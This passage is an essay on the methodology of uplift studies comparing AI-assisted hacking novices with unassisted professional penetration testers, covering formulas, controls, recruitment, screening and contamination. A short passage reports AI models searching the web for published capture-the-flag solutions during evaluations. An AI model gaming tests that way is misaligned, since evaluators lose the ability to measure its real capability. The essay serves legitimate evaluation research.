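# Comparing AI-assisted novices with unassisted professional penetration testers

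## The question and the four groups it involves

Penetration testing is the practice of attacking a computer system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses before a criminal does. Professional penetration testers use the tools and techniques of real intruders, then report what they found to the client. In *CHECK penetration testing*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares a penetration test to a health check at the doctor's. Some researchers who study the misuse of AI now ask whether a person with little hacking skill performs as well with an AI system as a professional penetration tester does without one.

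### What penetration testers do

The US standards institute NIST divides penetration testing into four phases in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008). In the planning phase, the tester and the client agree on rules and goals before any testing begins. In the discovery phase, the tester identifies the machines on the network and the services they run, including their versions, and compares these with lists of known vulnerabilities. In the attack phase, the tester tries to exploit the suspected vulnerabilities. A successful exploit often gives only partial access, which the tester uses to find further weaknesses and attack again. Reporting runs alongside the other phases and ends with a document that describes the vulnerabilities, rates the risk and recommends repairs. NIST expects testers to have at least extensive knowledge of networks and operating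 systems, advanced knowledge of vulnerabilities and exploits, and some knowledge of how to evade detection.

Professional penetration testers document weaknesses as well as find and exploit them. In *Penetration Testers*, an entry in the US occupational database O*NET, documenting findings has the highest importance rating of any task, at 96. Identifying weaknesses through penetration tests is rated 94, and attempting to gain access to networks, applications or computers is rated 84. Studies of AI misuse often leave out documentation and use capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises that a participant solves by retrieving a hidden string from a vulnerable system. This omission is reasonable because criminals don't have to report to a client. But a novice who matches professionals on such a challenge has matched them at finding and exploiting weaknesses, and perhaps not at the rest of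 their work.

### Uplift studies and the case for a professional yardstick

Researchers usually use a human uplift study to measure how much AI helps a would-be attacker. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 researchers who have run such studies, uses the term for randomised trials and similar methods that measure how access to AI changes people's performance on a task. In the simplest version, researchers recruit similar people, give a randomly chosen half of them an AI system, set everyone the same tasks and compare the scores. The half without AI is the control group, and the difference AI access makes is the uplift.

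The word "uplift" is slightly misleading, as Paskov and colleagues admit, because some of these studies find that AI does not improve performance. For that reason, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) instead uses "treatment effect" as its main label, which can be positive, zero or negative. But "uplift" is the established word in AI safety, and using it is harmless as long as readers remember that uplift can be negative.

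Suppose AI access raises novices' success rate by 18 percentage points. Whether that uplift is worrying depends partly on how capable the assisted novices become, which the figure alone doesn't show. Working professionals offer a reference point that people outside the field can understand. If AI brought many unskilled people up to a level that previously took years of practice, the supply of capable attackers would no longer depend on how many people had put in those years.

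A real case shows why comparing AI-assisted attackers with professionals is appealing but difficult. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes an attacker, probably one person or a small group, who used commercial AI services to compromise more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries within about five weeks. Amazon's investigators rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium and judged that an operation of this scale would previously have required a much larger and more skilled team. But the attacker got in through exposed management ports and weak passwords, mostly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks, and moved on from well-defended targets. The attacker arguably matched a professional in reach, but clearly not in depth. No one measured what the attacker could have done without AI, or what a professional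 would have done against the same targets.

The rules that AI developers set for themselves are loose in the same way. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, many capability thresholds refer to increasing human capabilities or automating expert-level work without specifying whether the humans in the comparison also have AI.

### Four groups, six comparisons

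Each participant is either a novice or a professional, and is either allowed to use AI or not. This gives four possible groups, and comparing each pair of groups answers a different question.

| Groups compared | Question |
|---|---|
| Novices with AI and novices without AI | How much does AI improve a novice's performance? |
| Professionals with AI and professionals without AI | How much does AI improve a professional's performance? |
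| Professionals without AI and novices without AI | How much is professional skill worth on these tasks? |
| Novices with AI and professionals without AI | Does an AI-assisted novice perform as well as an unassisted professional? |
| Professionals with AI and novices with AI | Does professional skill still matter when everyone has AI? |
| Professionals with AI and novices without AI | How far apart do skill and AI together put people? |

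A study comparing AI-assisted novices with unassisted professionals needs a third group, unassisted novices, to interpret the result. Without this control group, a tie could mean either that AI raised the novices to professional level or that the tasks were so easy that the novices would have matched the professionals without AI.

The question does not strictly require a group of professionals with AI, but leaving them out limits the conclusion. Skilled people can use AI too, so an AI-assisted novice who matches an unassisted professional may still be far behind an assisted one.

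Studies with all four groups are possible. For *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), OpenAI recruited 50 biology experts and 50 students, and randomly gave some of the experts and some of the students GPT-4 in addition to internet access. No published hacking trial appears to have both randomly assigned AI access and recruited a group of professionals. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, randomised AI access among 157 novices and more technical participants but had no professional group.

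Competitions offer limited evidence of how AI's benefit varies with skill. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* covers an event with 958 human-only teams and 120 teams that used AI agents under human oversight. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5 percent, and the best human-only team solved more challenges than the best AI team. This is weak evidence that AI helps less skilled people most, because a team's rank reflects any help it got from AI during the event as well as the skill its members brought with them.

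### Three formulas

Let N₀ be the average performance of novices without AI, N₁ that of novices with AI, and P₀ that of professionals without AI. Performance could be the share of tasks solved, a score or something else, as long as it is the same for everyone and higher is better. Let m be the margin, the largest difference that the researchers agree in advance to treat as unimportant. Then:

- **Uplift** = N₁ − N₀
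- **Share of the gap closed** = (N₁ − N₀) ÷ (P₀ − N₀)
- **Expert-equivalence** holds if P₀ − N₁ ≤ m

Two invented examples show how much these can differ. In the first, novices solve 10% of the tasks without AI and 28% with it, while professionals solve 70%. The uplift is 18 points. The original gap was 60 points, so AI has closed 18/60, or 30%, of it. The assisted novices are still 42 points behind the professionals, which is too far to count as expert-equivalence under any sensible margin.

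In the second example, novices solve 80% without AI and 90% with it, and professionals also solve 90%. The uplift is only 10 points, but it closes the whole gap, so expert-equivalence holds for any margin, even zero. A journalist could truthfully report that AI makes novices as good as professionals in this study. Yet AI helped novices less than in the first example, because they could already do nearly everything the professionals could.

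The share of the gap closed also becomes unreliable when the gap is small. If the professionals in the second example had scored 85% instead of 90%, the share would have risen from 100% to 200%. Lowering the professionals' score by the same 5 points in the first example raises the share only from 30% to about 33%. If professionals do no better than unassisted novices, there is no gap to close and the formula is meaningless.

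Some studies express uplift as a ratio. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists biology studies, including one with an uplift of 2.53 times for Claude Opus 4 and another in which novices' accuracy rose 4.16 times. Ratios make improvements from a low start look large. The first invented example is an uplift of 2.8 times, and the second is barely 1.1 times. But 2.8 times could also describe novices who went from 25% to 70% and matched the professionals. A ratio doesn't show how close novices are to expert-equivalence unless the starting level and the professional level are also given.

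All three formulas use true averages, but a study only samples people and tasks, so a claim of expert-equivalence also needs a statistical test.

### Controls and baselines

Researchers can randomly assign access to AI but not years of professional experience breaking into networks, so the comparison with professionals is a different kind of evidence from the uplift.

Random assignment makes the two groups of novices alike, on average, in talent, motivation, education, familiarity with Linux, and everything else except AI access. If the group with AI then does better by more than chance would explain, AI access is the likely cause. Professionals differ from novices in all of those other respects, and probably in some that nobody has thought to record. The difference between AI-assisted novices and unassisted professionals is therefore a benchmark that describes how the two groups' performance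 compares, and it can't be attributed to AI or any other single factor.

Paskov and colleagues define a *control condition* as the comparison group inside a study that allows researchers to identify AI's causal effect. They define a *baseline* as a reference point for judging the size of an uplift or comparing it across studies or over time. A *human baseline* is one anchored to what people can currently do. Here, unassisted novices are the control, and unassisted professionals, or the "reference group", supply the human baseline. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* points out that some researchers use "baseline" to mean the control group, while others use it to mean a measurement of the same participants before they get AI. Readers have to check which meaning applies in each study.

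A biology study by Scale AI had both a control group of novices limited to internet search and an outside benchmark of trained experts. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) had only an outside benchmark, people who had taken part in a national hacking competition. Its main subject, who was also the researcher, had a systems engineering background but no hacking experience, and solved four of five challenges with an AI tool. With one person and no control group, there is no way to tell how many of the four that person would have solved unaided.

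The share of the gap closed mixes the two sorts of evidence. Its numerator, the uplift, can be a causal effect, but its denominator depends on which professionals took part. If the first invented example had used stronger professionals who solved 90% of the tasks, the share would have dropped from 30% to 22.5%, even though AI's effect on the novices was the same.

Participants in the control group may use AI even though they are meant to work without it. Control groups usually have ordinary internet access, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) notes that search engines increasingly have AI built in. Participants can also open a commercial chatbot after hours. Such use is called contamination, and if the AI helps them, the measured uplift will be too small.

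### What "assisted" means

"With AI" can mean with a chat assistant or with an agent. A *chat assistant* answers questions while the person carries out the work. A novice therefore has to describe the situation, understand the reply, type the commands and notice when something has gone wrong. An *agent* runs commands and pursues a goal with little or no human direction. The person states the goal and steps in if the agent gets stuck.

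The attacker in the AWS case, who used the first arrangement, had AI-written plans with technically accurate commands, but struggled to adapt when a network differed from the plan and could not debug an exploit that failed. An agent that reads the error message and tries again does some of that adapting and debugging itself.

A follow-up to the RAND trial of 157 people shows how much this can change. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the trial's challenges to Claude Code, an Anthropic agent. Participants who used 2025 models as chatbots had eight hours to work on the harder challenges and almost never solved them. The agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from simple prompts that contained no meaningful hacking knowledge. The researchers intervened only when a process hung.

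The researchers operated the agent themselves, so this was not a second uplift trial. The agent also ran on newer models than the participants had used, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the switch from chat to agent alone. Still, using an agent changes what a test of "AI-assisted novices" would measure. A score with a chat assistant reflects both the AI and the person's ability to use it, but a person using a capable agent contributes very little, so comparing assisted novices with professionals is close to comparing the agent with professionals. Sperisen and colleagues mention one remaining obstacle for novices, installing and running Claude Code. Some non-technical people may still find that daunting, though a chatbot can help them with it.

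## Who counts as a professional, and how to recruit them

Whichever kind of AI the novices get, they have to reach P₀, the average performance of professionals without AI. P₀ depends on who the professionals are. Most countries don't require a licence to work as a penetration tester, so researchers have to define "professional" themselves. They then have to persuade enough people who fit the definition to spend hours or days on a study.

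### Six possible definitions

The obvious definition of a professional is someone whom an employer or client pays to attack systems. This excludes students and hobbyists, and researchers can check it. But job titles are imprecise. Some penetration testers mostly run automated scanners and write up the results, while some people with a vaguer title, such as "security engineer", break into systems every week. The definition also leaves out competition players and independent bug hunters, who may be very good. The term "security professional" is even less precise. The page for the Maryland Cybersecurity Center's *Security Professional Research Panel*, a standing list of people willing to take part in studies, gives secure software development, network defence and system administration as examples of relevant work, none of which requires attacking systems.

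Self-report is the cheapest method. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta sorted its volunteers into experts and novices by what they reported about their work, competition experience and certificates. But people can misjudge themselves, and some will lie if a study pays. For *Beyond the Prank* (2026), an interview study of people who deliberately waste scammers' time, the researchers expected impostors. They advertised a study of "scambaiting" in general and did not mention the one type of scam they cared about, so applicants couldn't tailor their answers to it. They also checked answers for consistency and competence. They interviewed 18 of the 146 applicants, and another 37 passed the screening but never replied to the invitation. The same approach should work for penetration testers. Researchers can advertise a cybersecurity study and ask people what they do without revealing which answers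 will get them in.

Years of experience are more specific than a self-rating, and a CV can back them up. GAMBiT, a series of American hacking experiments, asked candidates about their years and type of experience, team size, preferred operating system and campaign length. These questions appear in the *ReSCIND Performer HSR Dataset Cover Sheet* from IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. Somebody who had never worked on a real engagement might struggle to answer all of them plausibly. But long experience doesn't guarantee skill, since ten years of routine compliance tests may teach less than two years on a good team. A five-year minimum would also exclude talented people in their early twenties.

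A certificate shows that a person once met a fixed standard. A common choice is the OSCP (Offensive Security Certified Professional), which candidates earn by breaking into machines in a long practical exam. Its holders range from people who barely passed last month to veterans who found it easy, and a ten-year-old certificate is weak evidence of current skill. Requiring the certificate also excludes capable people who had no employer to pay for the exam or never saw a need to take it.

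A skills test measures ability more directly, but tests vary widely. *Decoys in Cybersecurity* (2021) required candidates to get seven of ten questions on basic security knowledge right. Of the 95 who took the test, 71 passed, even though the researchers recruited partly through university mailing lists and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Only 77% of the participants had taken a cybersecurity course. That may have been fine for a one-hour study of decoys, but a test like this would let many novices into a professional group. A practical test, in which candidates have to break into a system, is much harder to pass on general knowledge, but it takes longer, which puts off busy people.

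Researchers can also consider the vulnerabilities candidates have found. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, asked their candidates about published vulnerability disclosures and the severity of each. A public disclosure is hard to fake, and it shows that the person succeeded against real software rather than in an exercise. But a penetration tester's findings usually belong to the client and stay confidential, so an excellent tester may have no public record. This criterion favours people who hunt for bugs in software products, which is a somewhat different job from testing a company's network.

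### The GAMBiT experiments

GAMBiT (Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats) provides rare direct evidence on how well some of these criteria predict performance. IARPA funded the project to test whether defenders can exploit attackers' cognitive biases, for example by planting tempting but risky credentials. The test required people who could attack a realistic network for two days.

*Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) Experiments* (Beltz, Doty and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments between July 2024 and March 2025. Each participant spent two eight-hour days on a private copy of a cyber range, a simulated company network of about 40 machines built for attack exercises. Everyone started from the same virtual machine, which ran Kali Linux and came with hacking tools. They had to map the network, identify valuable machines and steal sensitive files, and their objectives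 changed every four hours. IARPA's *ReSCIND Data Sets* lists 19 participants in the first experiment, 20 in the second and 22 in the third, for a total of 61.

Recruiting those 61 took many candidates, and *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT)* (Beltz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the numbers at each stage. The researchers recruited for the second and third experiments together.

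| Stage | First experiment | Second and third | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressed interest | 96 | 238 | 334 |
| Completed the initial screening | 83 | 186 | 269 |
| Passed the initial screening | 56 | 147 | 203 |
| Completed the skills test | 45 | 103 | 148 |
| Passed the skills test | 27 | 73 | 100 |
| Got a slot | 25 | 64 | 89 |
| Completed the experiment | 19 | 42 | 61 |

Of the 269 people who completed the initial screening, 208 never completed an experiment. Of those 208, 114 failed a stage (66 the initial screening and 48 the skills test). The other 94 passed every stage they completed, but did not complete the skills test, did not get a slot, or did not finish the two days. So the final group reflects who had the time and patience as well as who met the standard. This could have made the group less skilled, if busy senior testers were the most likely to drop out, or more skilled,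 if people who felt out of their depth were.

### How well the certificate and the test predicted progress

*Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) uses the GAMBiT data to compare the OSCP with the project's own skills test, a capture-the-flag exercise called Cedar Bunny. OSCP holders scored significantly higher on the test than non-holders (p < 0.001) and got further in the two-day experiment (p = 0.002). Test scores correlated with progress in the experiment at ρ = 0.344, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that the test and the experiment ranked everyone in the same order. Adding the test score to a prediction based on the certificate alone explained a further 5.2% of the variance in participants' progress.

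There are reasons to think the test is a better filter than it appears from these numbers. Squaring the correlation gives about 0.12, so the test accounts for only around 12% of the variation in people's ranks.

*Understanding Cybersecurity Skill Levels Through Psychological Measures* (Oh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes clear that everyone in the experiments had already passed the test. Removing the low scorers weakens a correlation, just as height predicts success less well among professional basketball players than among the general public. About two-thirds of those who took the test passed. If scores follow a normal distribution and the people who passed and then dropped out were typical, the standard correction gives a correlation of roughly 0.47 among everyone who took the test.

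The measure of progress was also coarse. Beltz and colleagues ranked the parts of the network from 1 at the entry point to 12 at the deepest targets, and most participants never got past rank 2. When so many people tie near the bottom, no test can predict their order well. In two of the three experiments, the planted traps, which were meant to send people the wrong way, added more noise.

The 5.2% measures how much the test adds to the certificate's prediction, not how well the test predicts on its own. The certificate went into the prediction first, so everything that both predict counts toward the certificate.

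The researchers propose screening candidates mainly by certificate, with a skills test to find capable people who have none. That seems sensible. Checking a certificate takes minutes, and a test that adds only a little is still worth including if it keeps the group from consisting entirely of people who could afford the same exam.

It is less clear that the 61 people who passed the screen were professionals. IARPA calls them "red team participants" (a red team imitates real intruders to test an organisation's defences). But Oh and colleagues suggest that future research use broader samples, "including professional red-teamers", so people could evidently pass the screen without working in the field. Most participants didn't get past rank 2, which might be because the network was hard or because their abilities were mixed. Beltz and colleagues put people with higher test scores in an "expert"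 division, which got further than the "open" one (p = 0.0424). Researchers who need a professional reference group from these data would do better to use only the experts or only the OSCP holders.

### How screening moves the bar

Suppose a large pool of candidates' scores on a study's tasks would be normally distributed. The researchers give everyone a screening test and keep the top-scoring half.

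A perfect test would select exactly the better half of the performers. In a normal distribution, the mean of the upper half is φ(0) ÷ 0.5 ≈ 0.8 standard deviations above the overall mean, where φ(0) ≈ 0.399 is the height of the standard normal curve at its centre.

If a test's correlation with performance is r, people who score one standard deviation above average on the test will, on average, perform r standard deviations above average on the tasks. Screening with that test therefore yields r times the gain of screening with a perfect one. Keeping the top half of scorers on a perfect test would raise average performance by 0.798 standard deviations. With GAMBiT's correlation of 0.344, it raises average performance by 0.344 × 0.798 ≈ 0.27 standard deviations.

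| Candidates kept | Gain with a perfect test | Gain with a correlation of 0.344 |
|---|---|---|
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Top quarter | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 0.60 |

A stricter cutoff doesn't make up for a weak test. Keeping only the top tenth of candidates on the weaker test gains less than keeping the top half on a perfect one. If the true correlation is nearer 0.47, keeping the top tenth gains about 0.82 standard deviations, roughly the same as keeping the top half on a perfect test. Few studies of professionals could turn away that many candidates anyway.

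The choice of screening test can decide whether a study finds expert-equivalence. In a hypothetical study, the candidates for the professional group would average 50 points out of 100 on the tasks, with a standard deviation of 20. The AI-assisted novices average 58, and the researchers have set a margin of 5 points. If the researchers recruit the candidates who score in the top half on a perfect test, the professionals' average (P₀) is about 66, so the novices are 8 points behind and fall outside the margin. If they use a test like GAMBiT's, P₀ is about 55.5 and the novices are ahead. The novices and the AI are the same in both cases, and in both the researchers could truthfully report that their professionals were in the top half on a skills test.

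Researchers should fix the screening rule before they see any results. Otherwise, someone who dislikes the outcome can change it by tightening or loosening the definition of a professional. Researchers should also publish the professionals' certificates, experience and test scores, so that readers can judge how strict the screening was.

### How many professionals a study can get

Studies can recruit far more professionals than GAMBiT did. *The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) describes a cyber deception experiment with 132 professional red teamers, the largest of its kind the researchers knew of. The experiment tested how decoy machines, and warnings about deception, affect attackers. Earlier studies had mostly used students or anonymous people on the internet, and the researchers considered neither group a good guide to sophisticated attackers.

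The researchers, most of whom worked for the US Department of Defense or Sandia National Laboratories, reached their sample size by subcontracting participants through companies in several states. Up to ten people at a time came for two days of hacking. The researchers also offered a $25 gift card for voluntary psychological and physiological measurements. All but six people agreed to these. Those six had to write an extended report instead, so they could not leave earlier by declining.

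Ferguson-Walter and colleagues describe the result as a "broad, random sample" of professional red teamers. It is fair to call the sample broad, but not random, because companies could choose whether to take the contract and may well have sent whoever was not busy with a client. Still, this approach avoids some of the self-selection in GAMBiT, where people had to volunteer, take a test and find two free days. It is probably the best model for a study that needs a large professional group, if the funder can pay for it.

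Most of the red teamers were men under 35 whose highest qualification was a bachelor's degree. In their jobs, they usually worked in groups of two or three on engagements lasting one to two weeks, but in the study they worked alone and had one day for each network. The researchers accepted this loss of realism to get a larger sample.

ReSCIND, the IARPA programme that included GAMBiT, has tried many other sources of participants. IARPA lists studies at hacking events in Thailand, Italy and Argentina, online contests with players from around the world, and planned or ongoing work with US Navy cyber warfare technicians and university students. Studies that demand more seem to get fewer people. One study had 420 participants, who passed a knowledge test and then made a series of separate cyber decisions. Another had 111 "cyber expert participants", who worked through six fictional attacks. Two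 one-hour hacking tasks had 34 participants each, and GAMBiT's two-day experiments had about 20 each. The studies also differed in screening and budget, so task length may not be the only reason.

### Pay and confidentiality

Pay varies by a factor of about a hundred. Participants in *Decoys in Cybersecurity* got $12 for an hour, plus a bonus of up to $10. *Honeyquest* (2024), a study of how attractive different decoys are to attackers, offered one group of 22 security professionals a chance to win a €50 gift card. Stanford's *Calling for top cyber talent* advertises a flat $2,000 for about ten hours. Lin and colleagues paid their ten testers the same amount, or about $200 an hour, which is generous compared with the $60 an hour they estimate a professional penetration tester normally costs. The pay probably has to be generous, because professionals who join a study give up paid work or free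 time.

How researchers pay can matter as well as how much. A flat fee is simple and doesn't deter people who are unsure of themselves, but unlike payment by results, it gives participants no reason to keep trying after a frustrating first hour. GrammaTech's *Cybersecurity Study Stage 4 Released*, a recruitment notice for another IARPA-funded project, offers $5 to $30 for each completed objective, with a minimum of $150 and an expected maximum of $850 over several sessions. Payment by results may deter people who expect to do badly, and if those people are professionals, the novices will be compared with a higher standard. The worst arrangement would be to pay the two groups differently. If professionals get a flat fee while novices compete for a prize, the novices may catch up partly because they are trying harder.

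Recruiters also have to reach the right people. Quorum Research's *Recruiting skilled human subjects for IARPA's ReSCIND Project* dismisses an existing option as "low wage, low skill" and recommends targeted advertising, with up to $10,000 in prizes. Quorum had an incentive to criticize the alternatives because it was selling its own recruitment service, but it is right that cheap general-purpose platforms are an unlikely place to find working penetration testers.

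Professionals also have reputations to protect, and a gift card would not compensate a tester whose employer learned that a student with a chatbot did better. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues promised not to give employers any results, and stored the data under subject numbers instead of names. GrammaTech suggests that participants use an email address with no connection to their online presence, and lets them withdraw their data within two weeks of finishing. Without protections like these, the people most worried about a poor score would stay away, and the study could not measure their skill.

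Confidentiality protects the researchers too. The red teamers in the Tularosa study had to sign an agreement not to reveal the tasks, vulnerabilities or defences, even to other participants. This is important when sessions run for months and participants may know each other from work, because one person who shares the answers could spoil the test for everyone who comes later.

### Employers, specialisms and seniority

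A company that studies its own staff can recruit quickly and keep sensitive material in-house, as Meta did. But colleagues have passed the same hiring process, use similar tools and may have learnt from each other, so a sample of thirty people from one security team represents that team much better than it represents the profession. If the employer also makes the AI, its staff may prefer a particular result.

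Specialism may matter even more. Penetration testing includes attacking websites, moving through Windows company networks, and binary exploitation (finding and abusing flaws in compiled programs). Someone excellent at one of these may be mediocre at another. If a reference group has equal numbers of all three specialists, the tasks all involve websites, and the web specialists solve 80% of them while the others solve 40%, the group averages about 53%. A study could then report that AI-assisted novices who solved 55% had matched the professionals. But a client who wanted a website tested would hire a web specialist, and the novices solved far fewer tasks than the web specialists did.

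Researchers can deal with this by recruiting professionals whose skills match the tasks. *Using Deception in Markov Game to Understand Adversarial Behaviors* (2022) ran 18 sessions with people the researchers already knew were skilled in vulnerability analysis and software exploitation, which its challenges required. In the Tularosa study, the participants' strongest areas included network reconnaissance, and the task was to penetrate a network. A study with a wide range of tasks could recruit several kinds of specialist and compare the novices with the relevant kind on each task. But it would need more professionals, and each comparison would rest on fewer people.

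Even within a specialism, working penetration testers range from juniors in their first year to team leaders with fifteen years' experience. The ten professionals in Lin and colleagues' study scored between 25.4 and 111.4, and the top five averaged more than twice as much as the bottom five. With a spread that wide, "as good as a professional" could describe very different levels of performance. A study that reports how many of its professionals the average novice beat, and how senior they were, is much more informative than one that gives only P₀.

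Cost pushes studies towards junior people. Paskov and colleagues report the same problem in other fields. One researcher who studied AI in legal work used law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Their interviewees described a trade-off between representative samples and feasible ones. Some researchers chose smaller, more carefully selected groups because the results would vary less and fewer people would drop out. Most of the studies Paskov and colleagues discussed used convenience samples, meaning whoever the researchers could reach through partner organisations, social media or direct invitations.

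### Professionals as stand-ins for attackers

Researchers who study misuse would ideally compare novices with real criminals or state hackers, but they can't recruit such people through adverts. Paskov and colleagues identify this as one of the main problems with recruitment. Researchers have to use stand-ins, whose motives, incentives and constraints differ from those of real attackers, and overlooking these differences can lead to overconfident conclusions.

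Studies differ somewhat on how well their participants represent real attackers. *Honeyquest* recruited through chat channels for security professionals and a local capture-the-flag team, and describes its participants' skills as "very similar to those of real attackers". Ferguson-Walter and colleagues are more cautious. They consider red teamers the closest group to malicious attackers that scientists can test, but write that nobody yet knows how well their results apply to other people who attack networks.

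The careful view is better, because similar skills don't guarantee similar behaviour. A penetration tester has permission, a contract and a deadline, and must not damage the client's systems, but doesn't risk arrest by setting off an alarm. A criminal can ignore the damage but has to worry about the police, and can abandon a difficult target for an easier one, as the attacker in the AWS case did. That attacker was also much less skilled than a good professional, so a professional reference group may be too strong a stand-in for many criminals. State operators can work in large teams for months with tools that nobody else has, so a lone tester with Kali Linux and eight hours may be too weak a stand-in for them.

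## Making tools, information and time equal

Researchers choose the test conditions, such as Kali Linux and an eight-hour limit, and other choices would give different values of P₀ and N₁. If novices get clearer instructions or more time than professionals, the comparison partly measures the effects of those differences. Some conditions are easy to hold constant, but for others, including the ban on AI, researchers first have to decide what the professionals should represent.

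### Conditions that both groups share

The workstation is the simplest thing to equalise. Researchers can give everyone a copy of the same virtual machine, as the GAMBiT team did, with the same processing power, which matters if a task involves guessing millions of passwords. But the same machine can still suit one group better. A penetration tester probably uses Kali Linux every week, while many novices have never typed a command. For the trial in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Meta accepted only volunteers who were familiar with a Linux terminal. That keeps a trial from mainly testing Linux skills, but it also excludes the people who would have struggled most, so the result applies only to fairly technical novices.

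Both groups also need the internet. Professionals look up documentation and download published exploits all the time, so a test that banned this would look nothing like their normal work. But players often publish step-by-step solutions to old capture-the-flag challenges, and participants could look these up. Peters (2025), a software engineer who measured the length of hacking tasks that AI models could complete, several times caught models searching the web for such solutions and had to restrict their network access. The best remedy is to write new challenges. Failing that, researchers can block the sites with the solutions for everyone.

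Starting credentials determine which part of an attack the study covers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests AI models on cyber ranges where the attacker already has initial access to the network, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* If a trial with people begins the same way, a novice who could never have broken in starts from the same position as a professional who could. This is fine in a study of what happens after a break-in, as long as nobody presents the result as covering a whole attack.

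The briefing can unintentionally favour professionals. A professional who reads "escalate privileges and reach the domain controller" can start work at once. A novice with AI can ask what it means, while a novice without AI may spend twenty minutes searching online. Defining the terms in plain language doesn't disadvantage the professionals, but it slightly reduces the measured uplift compared with a terse briefing, because chatbots explain jargon well.

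Hints mostly help people who are stuck, and novices get stuck more often. Researchers should therefore either offer no hints or give everyone the same ones at the same times. Support staff should repair broken machines but give no other help.

### A standard toolkit or the tester's own

Over the years, penetration testers collect scripts, lists of likely passwords, saved commands and often paid software. If they must all use the researchers' machine, some will spend the first hour looking for substitutes. Novices have no established habits, so they lose little. A standard toolkit therefore lowers P₀ and makes expert-equivalence easier to reach, for a reason unrelated to AI.

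Letting participants choose their own tools avoids this handicap but makes it hard to separate the effect of tools from that of skill. A tester whose employer pays for an expensive scanner may beat a better tester who uses free software, and if the professionals finish 15 points ahead of the novices, nobody can tell how many of those points came from the scanner. Participants' own laptops are also hard to supervise, and may even contain a language model that runs offline.

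The question here is whether a novice with AI can do what a professional can do at work, and scripts that a tester has written over ten years are arguably part of being a professional. Standardising everyone's tools would be right for a comparison of pure skill, but a reasonable compromise here is a standard machine to which people can add any non-AI software they like before the clock starts. Novices should have the same permission, since an AI system may well tell them to install something. Researchers can log what people add and check afterwards whether those who added more did better. Paid software remains awkward, because the study must either buy it for everyone or exclude it.

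### Keeping AI away from the professionals

A study that bans AI has to define it. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed pointed out that a control group always has some technology, and that people stop calling a technology AI once they are used to it. Programmers had autocomplete long before they had AI coding assistants. For hacking, a sensible rule would ban chatbots, agents and anything else that writes text or code on request, but allow ordinary scanners, even those that use machine learning to rank their findings.

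The interviewees proposed several ways to enforce such a rule. Researchers can monitor participants for AI use and remove those who break the rule, block AI sites on the network, or hand out restricted Chromebooks, which are laptops that mostly run a web browser. A Chromebook can't run most hacking tools, but it can display a remote attack machine, so a tester could still work on a full copy of Kali Linux. These measures don't stop participants from photographing the screen with a phone. Having them work in a supervised room would prevent that, but it makes recruitment harder.

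Another proposal was an amnesty, in which participants can admit without penalty after the study that they used AI, and the researchers exclude their data. An amnesty only works if people believe in it, so payment must not depend on the answer. Even then, a professional may prefer not to admit to cheating. Exclusion can also bias the result. If people mostly turn to AI when they are stuck, excluding them removes the weaker professionals and raises P₀. Researchers should report the result both with and without the people who admitted using AI.

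The harm from contamination depends on which group it affects. AI use in the control group shrinks the measured uplift, while AI use among professionals raises the score that assisted novices are compared against. Suppose that unassisted professionals would average 65 points, assisted novices average 62, and the equivalence margin is 5 points. The novices are within the margin. If a quarter of the professionals secretly use AI and average 85, the professional average rises to 70, the novices are 8 points behind, and the study wrongly rejects expert-equivalence. In a study of misuse, this is the more dangerous error because it understates what AI-assisted novices can do.

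Participants without AI can also pick up ideas from those who have it, for instance because they share an office. Paskov and colleagues call this "spillover". Their interviewees suggested limiting it by separating participants' schedules and recruiting from different places.

Search engines are the hardest case because participants can use AI without meaning to. Google now puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its results, so a tester who pastes in an error message may get an AI-written answer.

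Agarwal and Sen (2026) built a Chrome extension that removes these summaries, for an experiment on how the summaries change people's use of the web. The experiment's registration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, describes a plan to follow about 1,500 people for two weeks in three groups. One group sees the normal summaries, another sees none, and the third gets a version of Google with more AI than usual. A hacking study could install a similar extension on the professionals' machines. It would have to block other search engines or adapt the extension to them, and it couldn't do much about web pages written with a chatbot. Those pages are probably tolerable, though, because a generic page is much less useful than a system that answers questions about the participant's own target.

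The unassisted novices should get the same search engine as the professionals. Otherwise the difference between P₀ and N₀, which is meant to measure the effect of professional skill, would also include the effect of the summaries.

### Whether unassisted professionals still represent the trade

Banning AI may make the professionals less typical of their profession. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on a survey by CREST, an accreditation body for security testing companies. The survey covered 26 providers of threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate the attackers most likely to target a particular client, often a bank. Of these, 81% use AI beyond experimentation, and 65% expect it to support at least 40% of their tasks within a year.

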